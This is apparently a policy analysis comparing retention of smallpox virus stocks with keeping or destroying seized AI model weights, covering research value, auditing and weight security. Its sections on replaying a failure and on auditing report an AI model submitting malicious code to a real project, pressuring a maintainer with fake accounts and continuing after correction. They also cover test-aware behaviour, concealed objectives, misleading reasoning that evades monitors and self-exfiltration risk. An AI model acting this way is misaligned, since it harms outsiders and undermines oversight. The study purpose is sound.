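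In 1993, Brian Mahy, a senior CDC virologist, and colleagues made the scientific case for destruction in the journal *Science*. They argued that destroying the virus would do little harm to research, because scientists could learn most of what they needed from its sequence and from cloned fragments of its DNA, neither of which could start an epidemic. The CDC was itself one of the two institutions that held the virus.

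Namibia reminded other governments that they had authorised the research for a limited time, and questioned whether its benefits justified its costs. South Africa, Cameroon and Iran supported Namibia. Jordan, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, said that the existing sequences and diagnostic tests were sufficient and that neither area needed more research. Campaigners have also objected that two powerful states have a privilege that everyone else gave up.

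The People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, points out in *Smallpox eradication*, its comment for the 2024 Assembly, that inspectors keep finding improvements for the two centres to make. This is a fair reading of the inspection reports, though such findings can also show that inspections work. The network's other argument is less convincing. It claims that destroying the virus in 1996 would have prevented anyone from synthesising it, since nobody had sequenced it by then, but scientists had published complete sequences by 1994.

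### The case for retention

Wolfgang Joklik, a virologist at Duke University, replied to Mahy in the same issue of *Science*. One of his co-authors was Lev Sandakhchiev, VECTOR's director. They argued that scientists could learn from the live virus how an infection defeats the human immune system, and that destroying the declared stocks would not eliminate any virus that survived elsewhere.

Hidden stocks were central to the American government's case for keeping the virus. Kathleen Sebelius, then the US health secretary, argued in 2011 that the world needed better drugs and vaccines in case someone released virus from an undisclosed or forgotten collection. On this view, destroying the two known stocks would take away a tool for developing them without removing the virus an attacker might use.

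Three poxvirus specialists, Inger Damon, Clarissa Damaso and Grant McFadden, wrote in 2014 that the research agenda was still unfinished. Damon worked at CDC at the time, and she and Damaso are on WHO's list of advisory committee members. Their expertise is a reason to consult them, but a committee of people who have spent their careers on poxviruses is likely to see the value of the next experiment more clearly than the value of stopping.

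The committee has judged the need for live virus separately for each use. At its 2018 meeting, most members thought live virus was not needed to develop safer vaccines beyond those already approved for study. They were divided over whether it was needed for diagnostic tests. Most thought it was still needed for antiviral drugs, and they particularly wanted a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which US regulators had approved that July. According to a WHO report prepared for the 2024 debate, the committee had concluded that access to live virus remained essential and that developing more antivirals would take a long time.

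The main disagreement is over where the next outbreak would come from. If hidden or newly made virus is a realistic threat, better drugs are worth some risk, and the declared stocks help scientists test them. If it isn't, the most likely source is the two laboratories that hold the stocks. Synthetic biology has made this harder to settle. It strengthens the case for preparing, because a hostile laboratory might make the virus, but it also means that scientists could remake the virus if they needed it, so destroying the stocks would give up less than it once would have.

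### Why "temporary" retention lasted

Each postponement of the stocks' destruction required only that some useful research remained. In 2018 the committee found a strong case for keeping live virus only for work on antiviral drugs. It doubted that vaccines and diagnostics still required it, but the antiviral work was enough to justify keeping the stocks. New aims have also replaced old ones. Lewis (2023), in *Committee on the current state of Research, Development, and Stockpiling of Smallpox*, listed work for 2020 to 2023 that included sequencing dozens more isolates, testing 15 new compounds and developing mice with human immune cells. Mpox then became another reason to keep the virus, though it had hardly featured in the original debate.

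Destroying the stocks, by contrast, required agreement. The 1996 plan called for a second decision before they could be destroyed, and the 2002 resolution required consensus on a new date. A large majority was therefore not enough while the two countries holding the stocks objected. The Assembly also could not have enforced a vote against them, because American and Russian staff control the freezers.

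The usual reasoning about irreversible choices also favors delay. Economists call the benefit of putting off such a choice until more is known its option value. At every review, members could keep the virus for a few more years and still destroy it later, but they could not easily undo its destruction, so waiting looked prudent each time. The same argument will apply in 2029 and at every later review unless someone adds up the risk of all the extra years.

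The Assembly may still have been right to keep the stocks. The research contributed to drugs that doctors have since used against mpox, and successive inspections up to 2019 found the virus securely stored. Member states said in 2024 that the research had benefited public health and should be accessible to all, according to WHO's *Progress reports* to the 2025 Assembly. A government could reasonably have supported destruction in 1996 and retention in 2024. But the history does show that the word "temporary" had little effect by itself. The Assembly changed even the firm limit of 2002 when it met that year.

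This part of the comparison applies most easily to AI because it concerns how institutions make decisions and depends very little on what is being stored. Researchers could always propose another test of a seized model, and the officials who controlled it could always say it was too soon to erase it.

### Where the comparison with model weights holds

The smallpox debate was about a virus that the two holders had owned all along, so applying it to a confiscated AI model is an inference. The cases are broadly similar because in both, a few people guard something that could do great harm if they lost control of it but might help others prepare for similar threats. However, a model's weights differ from live variola virus in several ways that affect whether to keep them.

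A custodian can count virus samples and notice if a vial is missing. CDC has an electronic inventory that automatically records changes, and federal regulators check it every year. But a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. This favours destroying a model when the authorities believe they have every copy, because each year of storage adds to the risk of an unnoticed theft. The argument is much weaker for a model that is already circulating, since one more copy in a government vault adds little to the danger.

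One infected laboratory worker could accidentally start a smallpox outbreak that spreads from person to person. A sealed AI model is safer against accidents because nobody is running it. However, a thief would find the model easier to use. Growing and spreading smallpox takes laboratory skill and endangers the person doing it, while running a stolen model takes little hardware. A sealed model is more likely to be lost through theft than by accident, so on balance these differences favour destroying it.

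The world is also better prepared for a smallpox leak than for the leak of a dangerous AI model. WHO's 2019 report estimated that global stockpiles held 600 to 700 million doses of vaccine. Software companies can fix particular flaws that a stolen hacking model exploits, but they have no equivalent of a vaccine against everything a general-purpose model might do.

The knowledge needed to recreate smallpox would remain even if governments destroyed the last stocks. Variola's sequence is public, and a team led by Evans has already built the related horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Gavi's *Can an ancient virus be brought back to life?* (2026) stresses that recreating smallpox would require deliberate laboratory work, which WHO's rules forbid. By contrast, nobody can reconstruct a destroyed AI model from a description of it. Even a developer who repeated the training with the same code and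 data would probably get somewhat different weights, and the new model might lack the behaviour that made the first one worth studying.

Erasing a seized model may destroy the only example of a particular failure, while removing the model's abilities from the world only briefly, because other developers can build models with similar abilities by their own methods. This is a reason to keep a model if researchers could learn something unusual from it, but not to keep an ordinary fine-tuned image generator, which police could find again on another suspect's computer.

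Frozen variola can stay infectious for decades, and people have become more vulnerable to it since countries ended routine vaccination. Most confiscated AI models, by contrast, will probably become less dangerous with age. Software owners repair the flaws that a hacking model can exploit, and newer models surpass it, so a thief gains less from an old model than from a new one. This favours keeping the model sealed for a few years over destroying it immediately, because the risk of storing it is highest at first and then falls.

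Some models do not become less dangerous with age. A generator of child abuse images will be as harmful in ten years as it is today, and a thief might make an old model more capable by training it further or giving it better tools. A model's research value may also fade along with its danger, in which case the custodian should erase it once the useful work is done.

Scientists can learn a good deal about smallpox from its sequence without growing the virus, although they still need live virus to test some drugs. Investigators can likewise compare a model's weights with those of known models without running it, but they normally have to run it to find out what it does. Unlike a virus, a capable model might recognise that it was being tested and behave differently, or look for weaknesses in the software that confined it. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, began inside a test. These differences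 favour destroying a confiscated model over studying it, but they are a much weaker argument against keeping it sealed.

When WHO began supervising the smallpox stocks, it already had experts, member states and a record of eradicating the disease. No international body has a comparable mandate to approve experiments on seized AI models or inspect the places that hold them. A state that kept a model would judge its own security and its own reasons for continuing, without foreign observers. This favours destruction for now, but less strongly than the other risks of storage do, because without inspectors other countries would also find it hard to believe that the state had erased every copy. The smallpox arrangements also took time to develop. The two centres had been the only declared holders for about fifteen years before WHO created its present advisory committee, and regular inspections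 began later still.

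## What could be learned by studying a seized model

The two smallpox laboratories kept their stocks because WHO's members repeatedly accepted that useful research remained. A government that wanted to study a confiscated AI model would make a similar case, and it would need four things to be true:

- the model holds information that nobody can get elsewhere;
- that information would improve defences;
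- a public body is able to extract it;
- the results arrive before the model is out of date.

If any of these is false, running the model adds risk for little or no benefit. If each independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Research is a reason to keep a model, even a sealed one, only if someone might eventually learn from it.

### What "essential" meant for smallpox

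In 1999, the US Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the need for live variola (smallpox) virus. Each of its committee's conclusions was conditional, stating whether a particular aim would require live virus if scientists pursued it. The committee did not consider whether anyone would fund the work or whether the benefits justified keeping the virus, and it acknowledged that the risks of keeping the stocks "might well outweigh the benefits".

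For each aim, the committee also considered substitutes for live variola, such as related viruses, cloned pieces of variola's DNA, related viruses carrying a few variola genes, or a crippled variola that could not multiply. These were enough for much of the early work. Live virus was most often essential at the end, when researchers had to confirm that a drug or a new type of vaccine worked against variola itself.

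Two later reviews addressed similar questions. The Institute of Medicine's *Live Variola Virus* (2009) distinguished essential uses of live smallpox virus from merely useful ones. Its committee was not asked whether to keep the stocks either. The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) examined live virus as part of a wider study of American preparedness.

| Research aim | 1999 | 2009 | 2024 |
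|---|---|---|---|
| Antiviral drugs | Essential for development and full verification | Essential for the last stages before licensing | Essential for some drug targets and for the best final check |
| Vaccines | Needed only for some new types | Needed only for vaccines that leave no skin lesion | "Arguably essential" for the best final check |
| Detection and diagnosis | Helpful but not essential | Not needed, because DNA and proteins would do | Essential for the best final check |
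| Genetic sequencing | Needed for a limited time | Not needed if samples hold enough good DNA | More work needed |
| Animal models of smallpox | Essential | Expert review of the existing monkey model proposed | Essential |
| Basic discovery | Needed for some studies of the immune system | Worthwhile but not essential | Worthwhile, with no obvious link to preparedness |

In the row on diagnosis, the two committees reached different conclusions about the same virus because they used different standards. The 2009 committee asked what scientists needed to develop a test and found that DNA and proteins were enough. The 2024 committee asked what would best verify a test and concluded that it was live virus.

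The same problem would arise with a seized AI model. Learning how that particular model behaves requires running it, so a custodian could truthfully call almost any experiment essential. A review would be more useful if it asked whether a safer substitute could answer the question, and what anyone would do differently with the answer.

### What live virus contributed to drugs and vaccines

US regulators approved tecovirimat, the best-known drug to come out of smallpox research, mainly on evidence that did not involve live variola. There were no smallpox patients to test the drug on. Regulators relied instead on animal experiments and on safety data from 359 healthy adults, according to the review *From neglected to notoriety*. The National Academies report that the pivotal experiments used monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and rabbits infected with rabbitpox, because variola is difficult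 to use in animals. Experiments on monkeys infected with variola supplied further evidence.

Regulators also asked for tests of tecovirimat against a wider range of variola samples. Live virus is hardest to replace in these tests, because testing a related virus cannot show whether some strain of smallpox resists the drug.

The developers of brincidofovir, which US regulators approved in 2021, also relied on related viruses and added supporting studies with variola. A later laboratory study, *Tecovirimat is active against various MPXV strains*, found that brincidofovir had no specific effect on mpox virus, and attributed earlier signs of an effect to the drug's toxicity to cells. The study did not test variola, so it casts more doubt on the drug's use against mpox than against smallpox.

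Live variola contributed even less to the newer vaccines, although the 2009 committee concluded that it would be necessary to license any vaccine that leaves no skin lesion. MVA-BN is such a vaccine, made from a weakened form of vaccinia, the related virus used in all US-approved smallpox vaccines. Live virus may have increased confidence in MVA-BN, but US regulators licensed it in 2019 without waiting for a comparison using variola that they had requested. That study was still under way in 2023.

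Mpox then allowed doctors to test tecovirimat on sick people. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* reviews four trials that compared the drug with a placebo, and none found that it healed patients faster. The largest, PALM007, enrolled 597 patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and found no reduction in deaths either. In another, STOMP, 275 adults received tecovirimat and 137 a placebo for 14 days, according to CIDRAP's *Tpoxx doesn’t improve on placebo in achieving key mpox outcomes*. The trial's abstract, *tecovirimat for the treatment of mpox*, reports a recovery ratio of 0.98, where 1 means no difference. The 95% confidence interval was 0.74 to 1.31, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. The drug was safe in all four trials.

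Timing may partly explain the disappointing trial results. In *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, the drug worked in monkeys treated two or five days after infection but was largely ineffective in those treated on day nine, four days after skin lesions had appeared. Many mpox patients see a doctor only once they have lesions. Mpox is also a different disease from smallpox, so the trials do not prove that tecovirimat would fail in a smallpox outbreak. They do weaken the claim that the research has already helped against mpox, at least for the drug.

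Scientists can study a dangerous specimen successfully and still end up with a defence that works less well in practice than it did in the laboratory. Similarly, a filter that blocks a seized hacking model in a government laboratory might do little against the next model, or against the same model when other people use it.

### Replaying a failure

The best evidence that a working AI model can reveal something its records cannot comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had left internet access on and some safety filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model took actions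 that affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

The logs recorded what the model did and the reasoning it wrote, in which it treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise. They did not show whether this belief had caused the attack. If it had, telling the model the truth should have stopped it. In August AISI still described the evidence as "a mixed picture", as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*.

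*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) settled much of the question by rerunning the episode with different information. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

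The researchers then either let the model carry on for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Another AI system simulated the internet, so nothing the model did could reach anyone. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

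A simple misunderstanding cannot explain this, because the model kept attacking even in conditions where it gave the right answer when asked. The original logs could not have shown this, because they recorded only one version of events. Logs are better for counting how often something has happened. After similar incidents in its own tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found four cases of unauthorised access to real systems (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). To learn what would have prevented an attack, investigators have to change the conditions and run the model again.

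Järviniemi and colleagues also used the replay to catalogue 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common relied on a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. Every bad argument favoured carrying on with the attack. Such arguments could mislead the automated monitors that companies use to check a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own incidents because the reasoning made the attack look acceptable. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that its surroundings are fake.

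They were less certain about the cause. They suspected that training rewarded any reasoning that let the model finish its task, sound or not, but they did not know enough about Anthropic's training methods to check. Police who seized a model's weights without its training records would face the same obstacle.

AISI did this work without having to confiscate anything. It needed a model that still ran, the full text of its reasoning, and Anthropic's cooperation. The study is therefore a strong reason not to destroy a model before investigating it, but a weaker reason to move it into state custody. A government would need to take custody of the model if the owner was hostile, had disappeared, or could not be trusted to run the tests honestly.

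### Whether researchers could build a substitute

The main objection to studying seized models is that researchers can deliberately make flawed models to study instead. They call these "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other animals. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that they are useful because, when a flaw has arisen naturally, researchers often don't know the truth about it and struggle to control other variables. Someone who has planted a flaw knows exactly what an investigator should find. Researchers can also plant it in a model too weak to do much harm and share the result with other laboratories, whereas a seized hacking model would be too dangerous to share.

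Researchers can also find unplanned flaws in models that are already available. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Two newer Anthropic models tried in 1% or fewer, and the other two never did. Foreign models are often available too. AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, without anyone seizing it.

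Defenders of study reply that a planted flaw may differ from one that arose by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives this some support. It examined 33 purpose-built models and found that their narrow training left marks in their internal activity. An investigator can tell what the training was about by comparing such a model with the original. Flaws that emerge during a long and varied training run may leave no such obvious mark, so a tool that works on purpose-built models could fail on models whose flaws arose by accident.

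The way a model is built can also make its flaw harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as a rule for deciding whether to buy a car. The training had lowered the quality of the models' conversation to about 86% of the original model's score, and the naturalness of their written reasoning to about 47%.

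Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models with a gentler method that kept the same hidden rules. The logit lens, an inspection tool that translates a network's intermediate calculations into words, became better at recovering the rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most. In a second group of 19 models, the tool's success again rose with general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

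Built specimens can therefore mislead in either direction, so researchers can't correct for this by discounting every result. But none of this work compares planted flaws with accidental ones. Wang and colleagues compared their models with the undamaged originals, which had no known flaw, and the models were tiny by current standards. Their paper describes repairing some of the damage by blending the trained model's weights with those of the original. If such methods keep improving, the case for using real specimens will weaken.

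For now, the most convincing scientific use of a seized model is to check the substitutes that researchers build with planted flaws. If an inspection tool finds the flaws in dozens of these substitutes but misses a failure that investigators know a seized model has, researchers would have good reason to distrust the tool. This check would need only a few unusual specimens, so it does not justify keeping every model that police confiscate.

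An illegal image generator made from a public model would rarely be worth keeping to study. A company's unlawfully trained model might be, if it failed in a way that nobody had seen in other models. The strongest candidate is a foreign state's secret hacking model, because the state may have other copies and defenders couldn't learn exactly what those copies can do by studying a substitute.

### Whether investigators could find what is hidden

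Holding a model's weights does not guarantee that a public body can learn much from them. In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a language model the secret aim of pleasing reward models, the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. They invented about fifty quirks that reward models supposedly had, such as scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit some of the quirks and to conceal its aim when questioned. The model also exploited other quirks in the documents that it had not been trained to exploit.

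Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the data, probed the model's behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into more readable parts. The fourth team could only question the model and read its answers, and it did not find the aim.

The successful teams had access to the weights, but they also had the training data, in which documents about the judges' quirks were a strong clue. The experiment therefore cannot show that access to the weights made the difference. Only one team worked without the weights or the data, so its failure might also reflect its members' choices or bad luck. The result still suggests that a government should seize training records along with the weights.

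A much larger test found less benefit from looking inside a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to users. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model, using different sets of tools, and was allowed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

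The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The three best tools raised this to 52–58%. All three used a helper model to write many varied prompts, for instance ones that started the target's answer for it or gave it raw text to continue. Tools that read or altered the network's internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did little for the harder ones, and one of them made the investigator much less successful.

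The best tools worked without access to the network's internal activity, but they needed more control than many public chat services allow. A custodian could always use them, while an outside researcher would need the developer's permission. Results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted a behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents about the behaviour, but helped much less with models trained on examples of it. The investigator was a small model from 2025, so a current one would probably do better. However, it had been told that there was one behaviour to find, and nobody would know that about a seized model.

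AISI checked whether two earlier Anthropic models would sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they were behaving differently because they suspected a test. In the simulated hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replay. The newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5 did, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

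AISI has shown that a public body can learn useful information by studying a model, but such a body is likely to learn less about the models that most need investigating. Few governments have a team like AISI's, and even AISI had the developer's help. Investigators studying a foreign state's model would not have that help and might spend weeks just getting the model to run.

### Recognising copies, tracing makers and testing defences

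Some uses of a seized model are closer to police work than to science, and several don't require running it. For example, investigators who find a suspicious file elsewhere could check whether it is a copy of the seized model. A stored digital fingerprint is enough to identify an exact copy. Fine-tuning changes the fingerprint but leaves most of the weights close to the originals, so investigators could compare the two sets of weights directly.

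Investigators might not need the whole seized model to check whether another model is a copy of it. A random 1% of the weights would probably be enough to recognise an ordinary fine-tuned copy, and nobody could run the model from so small a part. WHO applies similar reasoning to pieces of the variola genome. However, someone could defeat a simple comparison by disguising the copy. The method would also fail for a derivative model trained on the seized model's answers, because the two would share no weights. Investigators would then have to look for unusual behaviour common to both models, and a working original would help because they could put new questions to it.

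A model's weights may also contain hints about who made it. If a suspect fine-tuned a public model, investigators can compare the two versions and may be able to tell what kind of material the suspect added, as the work on narrow fine-tuning suggests. That could support a prosecution, but knowing the kind of material doesn't establish who built the model. Accounts, payment records and training logs would usually identify a builder more reliably, and police can keep those without keeping the model.

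Testing defences is the best practical reason to run a seized model. A government could run a captured hacking model against an isolated replica of a power company's network, fix the weaknesses it exploited, and learn whether existing monitors would notice the attack. An army could use the same findings to attack someone else, which is one reason other countries might not welcome the research. To find and fix general weaknesses, a government can often use lawful models instead, as AISI did when it had frontier models search its own research platform for security mistakes. The seized model adds most when an attacker still has another copy, because defenders can then prepare for the tool they will face.

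### Whether the results would arrive in time

Research on an AI model has to move much faster than smallpox research did. The smallpox drug tecovirimat was still relevant when it was approved, nineteen years after the 1999 review. By contrast, AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released only four to seven months earlier.

AISI's replay suggests that a well-prepared team can study a model quickly enough for the findings to be useful. Its security staff noticed the incident on July 28, 2026, and the results came out on October 23, less than three months later. By then Anthropic had released models that rarely behaved as Mythos 5 had, so findings about Mythos 5 alone would have lost some of their value. But the same kind of attack had become more common in OpenAI's models, rising from none of the runs with GPT-5.5 to 32% with GPT-6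 Astra. The researchers' findings about unsound reasoning were therefore still useful.

A custodian starting without a laboratory, trained staff or the missing software could easily take longer than that. If a court let the state hold only a sealed copy until the last appeal ended, research could not begin until then, and a list of the software flaws the model could exploit would be nearly useless by the time anyone compiled it. An unusual failure of reasoning might still be worth investigating, unless newer models had already made it easy to study elsewhere.

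## How a kept model could escape or be stolen

Research and court cases take time, and a custodian could lose control of a model at any point while holding it. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Whoever obtains the files can copy them and pass them on, so recovering one copy achieves very little.

### Four ways to lose control

Sealing a model prevents it from causing a leak through its own actions. It also makes the other three routes to a leak less likely, but doesn't rule them out.

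| Route | Sealed copy | Copy under study |
|---|---|---|
| Outside theft | Possible, if a thief reaches the drive and its key | Easier, because computers and networks offer more ways in |
| Insider | Possible, but very few people need access | More likely, because researchers and engineers need regular access |
| Accident | Possible, for instance through a lost drive or a stray backup | More likely, for instance through a wrong network setting |
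| The model's own actions | Impossible while nobody runs it | Possible |

RAND, an American research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from guessing passwords to seizing the building by military force. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets of some kind. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Most of these methods don't work against a disconnected drive in a vault. A thief would have to break in or recruit someone with access.

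The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. An insider might take a bribe, give in to extortion, or be a foreign agent who applied for the job. Some thought a company could not secure a model's weights unless it reduced the number of people who could access them to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. The dispute matters much less for a sealed copy, because nobody needs to work with it.

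A kept model could also get out by accident, without an attacker. In the four cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic found in its own tests, the company's model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An equivalent mistake with a sealed model might be backup software that copies its files to an ordinary server, where thieves could take them without breaking into the vault.

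### Adding up the years

Small yearly risks add up over a long period of storage. Suppose that each site has the same chance p of a leak in each year, and that what happens at one site or in one year has no effect on any other. The chance that one site gets through one year safely is 1 − p. With n sites over T years, the custodians have to get through nT of these site-years, so the chance of at least one leak is:

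1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

If two sites each keep something for 40 years, roughly as the United States and Russia have kept smallpox, and each site has a 1% chance of a leak every year, the chance of at least one leak is about 55%. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the total falls to about 8%. One site that keeps a model for three years at a yearly risk of 1% has a total risk of only about 3%, so a custodian can greatly reduce the danger by keeping fewer copies for less time, even if its security does not improve.

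Nobody knows the yearly risk p for a confiscated AI model, since no government is known to have kept a frontier model. The smallpox record is not a good substitute. No escape is publicly known from either of the two remaining smallpox collections in about 80 site-years combined. But there would have been a 45% chance of no escapes even if the yearly risk at each site had been 1%, and a 5% chance if it had been 3.7%. The record is therefore too short to tell a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, although the long-term risks are very different.

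A record of no known thefts is even weaker evidence of security for weights than for physical objects, because a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state hacking operations they knew of had never become public. The risk of theft also depends on how badly someone wants the model and how good their tools are, and both can change within months.

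The assumption of independence may also be wrong. Two sites might buy the same equipment, run the same software or hire the same contractor, so that one mistake exposes both. All four incidents that Anthropic found happened in tests built by one outside partner. For a given p, shared failures make the formula overstate the chance of at least one leak. If two sites always failed in the same years, 40 years at 1% would give a 33% chance of a leak instead of 55%.

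Bad years can also cluster, so the formula understates the risk if the custodian estimated p from good years. A budget cut, a war or a new method of attack could raise the risk at every site for years. The formula cannot establish that a particular vault is safe, and is best used to compare plans, such as keeping a model at one site or two, or for three years or forty.

### What custodians have lost before

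Past losses show how each route to escape or theft works in practice. They cannot establish how likely a loss is, because people remember spectacular failures and rarely count the years in which nothing happened.

Chatham House's *Smallpox: Threat Resurrected* (2011) counted three smallpox laboratory accidents since the mid-1970s, one of them fatal. That accident killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, who worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She fell ill in August 1978 and died the next month. Her mother caught the disease from her and recovered. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, but in 1979 a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and nobody has established for certain how the virus reached her. The inquiry also found that official inspectors had twice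 let the work continue despite the laboratory's poor facilities.

The Birmingham case is better evidence about the risks of studying a virus than of storing one, because Parker would almost certainly have lived if the virus had stayed in a locked freezer. The custodian was a university rather than a government. The case also shows that passing an inspection does not prove a lab is safe.

The explosion at VECTOR, the Russian centre that holds one of the two smallpox collections, was probably less dangerous than it sounds. On September 16, 2019, a gas cylinder blew up during repair work, starting a fire, breaking windows and badly burning a worker. Russian officials said the room held no dangerous biological material, and no evidence of a release has emerged since. As far as outsiders can tell, the blast did not put the smallpox collection at risk, but they had to rely largely on Russian assurances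 because WHO's inspectors did not return until 2023.

In an earlier accident at VECTOR, in 2004, a scientist died after pricking herself with a needle contaminated with Ebola virus. As at Birmingham, the harm came from working with a dangerous virus, not from storing one.

The closest precedents for a stolen AI model are the hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017, because those tools were also files. Microsoft said they had come from the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Four weeks after the tools were published, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread from computer to computer, locking people's files and demanding a ransom. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. It also disrupted about a third of the National Health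 Service trusts in England.

The US government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry. If that is right, a weapon that one state had kept secret reached a hostile state within weeks. The NSA has never publicly explained how it lost the tools.

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA) hacking tools. In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of stealing them. According to the CIA's internal review, the agency did not notice the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later, and might still not have known if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet.

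The CIA theft is the most worrying precedent for a government that wants to keep a confiscated model. The thief already had access to the tools at a well-funded intelligence agency, and copied them while leaving the originals in place. The case applies less directly to a model in sealed storage, because CIA staff used and developed the tools as part of their work. An employee would have fewer chances to copy a drive that nobody opens, and any use of it would be easier to spot.

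### How well anyone can protect weights

In 2024 there was no common way to describe how secure a model was. RAND proposed five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack targets indiscriminately;
- SL2: professional hackers who make a moderate effort or take whatever target is easy;
- SL3: criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees;
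- SL4: most ordinary operations by the world's leading state hacking groups;
- SL5: most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The precautions become more burdensome at each level. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the experts it consulted believed the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system would seriously hinder a top state's best effort.

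That verdict is somewhat too pessimistic for a sealed model. RAND was writing about companies, which have to serve their models to customers over the internet, and much of the difficulty came from protecting weights while they were in use. A government that only wanted to store a drive wouldn't need customers, networks or chips, though it would still have to trust the people with the keys.

SL5 was still a target in 2026. That March, a non-profit task force with members from AI companies, government and the security industry published a draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), meant to make the level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The standard is designed to withstand an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It would keep the weights in rooms isolated from outside networks, with a physical limit on how much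 data can flow out. At one gigabyte a day, a thief would need almost three years to extract a one-terabyte model through the connection. The limit works because researchers' questions and the model's answers are tiny compared with the model itself.

Today's hardware does not fully support the plan. Thiergart and colleagues point out that some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and that commercial chipmakers do not design their security to withstand physical attack. The draft also counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, which is sensible because a model under study is already past the outer defences. However, it leaves specific measures against such a model to later versions.

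In the summer of 2026, *AI Security Priorities* warned that security was falling further behind the spread of AI, and listed a tamper-proof device for holding weights among the things engineers still had to develop. By then the US standards agency, NIST, had published only a first public draft of its analysis of AI data-centre security, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

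RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), the most optimistic assessment, argues that governments and companies could now build SL5 sites for running models, using proven technology. One component is the data diode, a device that lets information pass in only one direction. But the next steps the paper recommends are detailed design and prototypes, so these sites are still a proposal.

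Searches up to early December 2026 found no public evidence that any government facility meets SL5, though a secret one might exist. Governments have long experience of storing top-secret material, but the 2024 benchmark requires equivalent protection and much more. The NSA and the CIA lost their tools despite strict secrecy rules. A state that seized a dangerous model this month should therefore assume that a determined foreign government could steal it.

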